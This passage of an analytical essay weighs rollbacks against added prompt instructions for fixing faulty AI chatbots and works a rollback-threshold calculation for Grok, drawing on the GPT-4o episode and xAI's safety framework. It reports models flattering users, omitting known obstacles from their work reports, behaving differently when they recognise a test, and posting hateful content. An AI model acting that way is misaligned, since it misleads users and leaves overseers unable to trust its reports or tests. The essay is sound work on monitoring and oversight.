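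In this account, the prompt appears only as part of the remedy. McLaughlin may still have been partly right, since a model trained to please could respond especially strongly to an instruction to match the user. OpenAI could have measured this by testing all four combinations of the old and new models and prompts. Neither of its two public accounts reports such a test or how much the Sunday patch helped. But the company went ahead with the full rollback the next day, so it evidently didn't think the patch was enough. The shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised changes to both training and prompts.

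Rolling back to an older model helps only if that model lacks the fault. OpenAI had an earlier version with more balanced behaviour. If Musk was right about Grok's foundation model, an earlier Grok trained on similar data might have been no better. A rollback also removes good changes along with bad ones, and OpenAI's update had included work on memory and more recent information.

The ChatGPT rollback also did not correct advice that people had already received. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and their conversations were private. X could at least find and delete Grok's public posts, but someone who had quit a job with ChatGPT's encouragement would get no correction.

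### When a company adds an instruction instead

Companies still use prompts to treat faults in newer models. According to the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, both models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they report on their work (discussed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). For example, a model might not mention that a file it needed was missing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that instructions added to Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

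That is good evidence that an added instruction can improve the behaviour of a very capable model. But the instructions are part of Codex and the models still have the tendency, so a developer who builds a different tool on GPT-6.2 without similar instructions presumably gets the original behaviour. xAI's July patches for Grok 4 had the same limitation.

The new models also make such fixes harder to verify. Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested. If a model follows an added instruction more carefully during a test than in ordinary work, the test will exaggerate the instruction's benefit. xAI warns in its framework that a model may behave differently if it can recognize the test environment.

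Patches can also interfere with one another. Neumann and colleagues cite studies in which answers became less stable when there were more guidelines, when guidelines conflicted, or when their order changed. One added sentence may work well, but as additions accumulate, later ones may weaken earlier ones. Reverting adds no new instructions, which is a good reason to prefer it whenever a sound earlier version exists.

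The review also covers successes, such as defensive prompts that blocked many malicious requests. A company therefore has to test how an instruction affects its own product before relying on that instruction, and test again when the model changes.

### A rollback threshold in numbers

A fast remedy is of little use if nobody decides to apply it. A team can make part of that decision in advance by setting a rollback threshold. The following example is illustrative and does not use xAI's figures.

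Suppose a bot posts 100,000 replies a day, evenly spread, and a filter checks each one for hateful content. The filter wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless replies. That makes 100 false flags a day, or about 4.2 an hour. The company decides to roll back the prompt if there are 10 flags within one clock hour.

If false flags occur independently, their number in an hour follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of random events. With an average of λ = 4.17, the probability of exactly *k* flags is e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!. The probabilities for 0 to 9 flags add up to about 0.989, so the chance of 10 or more is about 0.011. False flags alone therefore trip the limit in roughly one hour out of 95, or about once every four days.

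Now suppose a bad update makes the bot post 100 hateful replies an hour and the filter detects them all. Together with the false flags, that is about 104 an hour, and the tenth comes after about six minutes. A slightly higher limit costs very little time and prevents most of the false trips:

| Flags per clock hour | Average time between false trips | Time to trip at 100 offences an hour |
|---|---|---|
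| 10 | 4 days | 6 minutes |
| 12 | 1 month | 7 minutes |
| 15 | 3.6 years | 9 minutes |

A bot posting a steady 100 hateful replies an hour would post about 10 before the lowest limit tripped, compared with 1,600 over the 16 hours that xAI's faulty update was active. The reduction in July would have been smaller, because the hateful replies probably didn't come at a steady rate. If few came overnight, the limit might not have tripped until Tuesday morning. Even then, it could have stopped the bot more than three hours earlier.

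The figure of 3.6 years is too optimistic for a real bot, because false flags come in clusters. A film about the Nazis or a trial for a racist murder would prompt thousands of legitimate questions, and a crude filter might flag many of the answers, since Grok may need to quote a neo-Nazi claim to refute it. False flags also increase with traffic. At the 26,000 replies an hour that Grok was posting in late August 2025, the same filter would produce 26 false flags an hour and trip all three limits almost every hour. A company would do better to set its limit as a share of replies, based on several ordinary weeks.

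It also has to specify what happens when the limit is exceeded. In July, automatically restoring the published template would have left the eleven old instructions in place. A safer rule would undo the most recent release, whether it changed a prompt, code or a model, and turn off replies if the flags continued for another ten minutes.

### Who sets the limit, and what it would miss

The person who wrote or ordered an edit is a poor choice to set its limit. If Musk announces an improvement to Grok on Friday, an employee who proposes undoing it on Tuesday has to tell him that it failed. If the limit was set the week before, the employee can point to a number. This works only if nobody can quietly raise the limit once flags arrive. The company could allow overrides but require a named person to give a written reason.

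Choosing the limit requires political as well as statistical judgement, because someone has to define "hateful". Musk wanted Grok to make politically incorrect claims, and a broad filter could block opinions that he and many users consider legitimate. xAI could avoid most of the dispute over the definition by starting with a narrow list, such as praise for Hitler, ethnic slurs and calls for violence against a group. The company apologized for posts of this sort in July, so it would have little reason to object to counting them.

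After a false alarm, users lose the service for a while, and engineers may lose a good edit. If most alarms are false, staff will start to ignore them. Trolls could also trip the limit deliberately by coaxing the bot into hateful posts, but if a few users can push it into praising Hitler ten times in an hour, it has a fault that justifies stopping it. Setting a lower limit that only alerts staff and a higher one that triggers the rollback would reduce most of these problems.

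A threshold for hateful replies would have missed the February fault because the answers looked polite. It might also have missed most of the "white genocide" replies in May, which didn't endorse the claim. A count of replies that mentioned South Africa in unrelated threads would have risen sharply within hours. Neither measure would have detected Grok 4 searching for Musk's views, because the searches happened before the answer.

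Slow faults are also hard to catch. If the bot posted three hateful replies an hour, the limit of 10 would trip in about one hour out of five, and the limit of 15 in fewer than one out of a hundred. An error budget works better. Three an hour is more than 2,000 a month, so a monthly budget of 200 confirmed offences would run out in less than three days.

Some measurements even improve during a fault. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. A few expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update based on the positive results, a decision it later called wrong. A rollback threshold based on user satisfaction would not have been triggered, because people enjoy flattery. OpenAI has since committed to blocking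 releases over behaviour problems even when the only evidence is proxy measurements or testers' impressions.

### xAI's published limits

xAI does not appear to have published a rollback threshold for hateful output. In its December 2025 framework, xAI set two numerical limits. One was the 1-in-20 limit on restricted biology and chemistry questions, which it has since dropped. The other required a model to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. Both were conditions for releasing a model, and neither applied to replies from a bot already in use. xAI said it planned to add more.

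In its framework, xAI also counts sycophancy among the tendencies it measures. It cites OpenAI's statement on GPT-4o as an example of the problem, but sets no limit for sycophancy either.

xAI may have limits that it hasn't published. It lists automatic alerts for "threshold breaches" among its ways to detect incidents, but doesn't say what the thresholds are. It also lists monitoring public comments on X, which depends on people complaining after Grok has already posted.

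The strongest step in the framework is a shutdown. xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if leaving it on would materially and unjustifiably make a catastrophic event more likely. The California law that the framework follows defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving dangers such as a weapon of mass destruction or a model that escapes its developer's control. The July posts were far below that threshold, so although xAI switched the bot off, nothing in the framework would have required it to.
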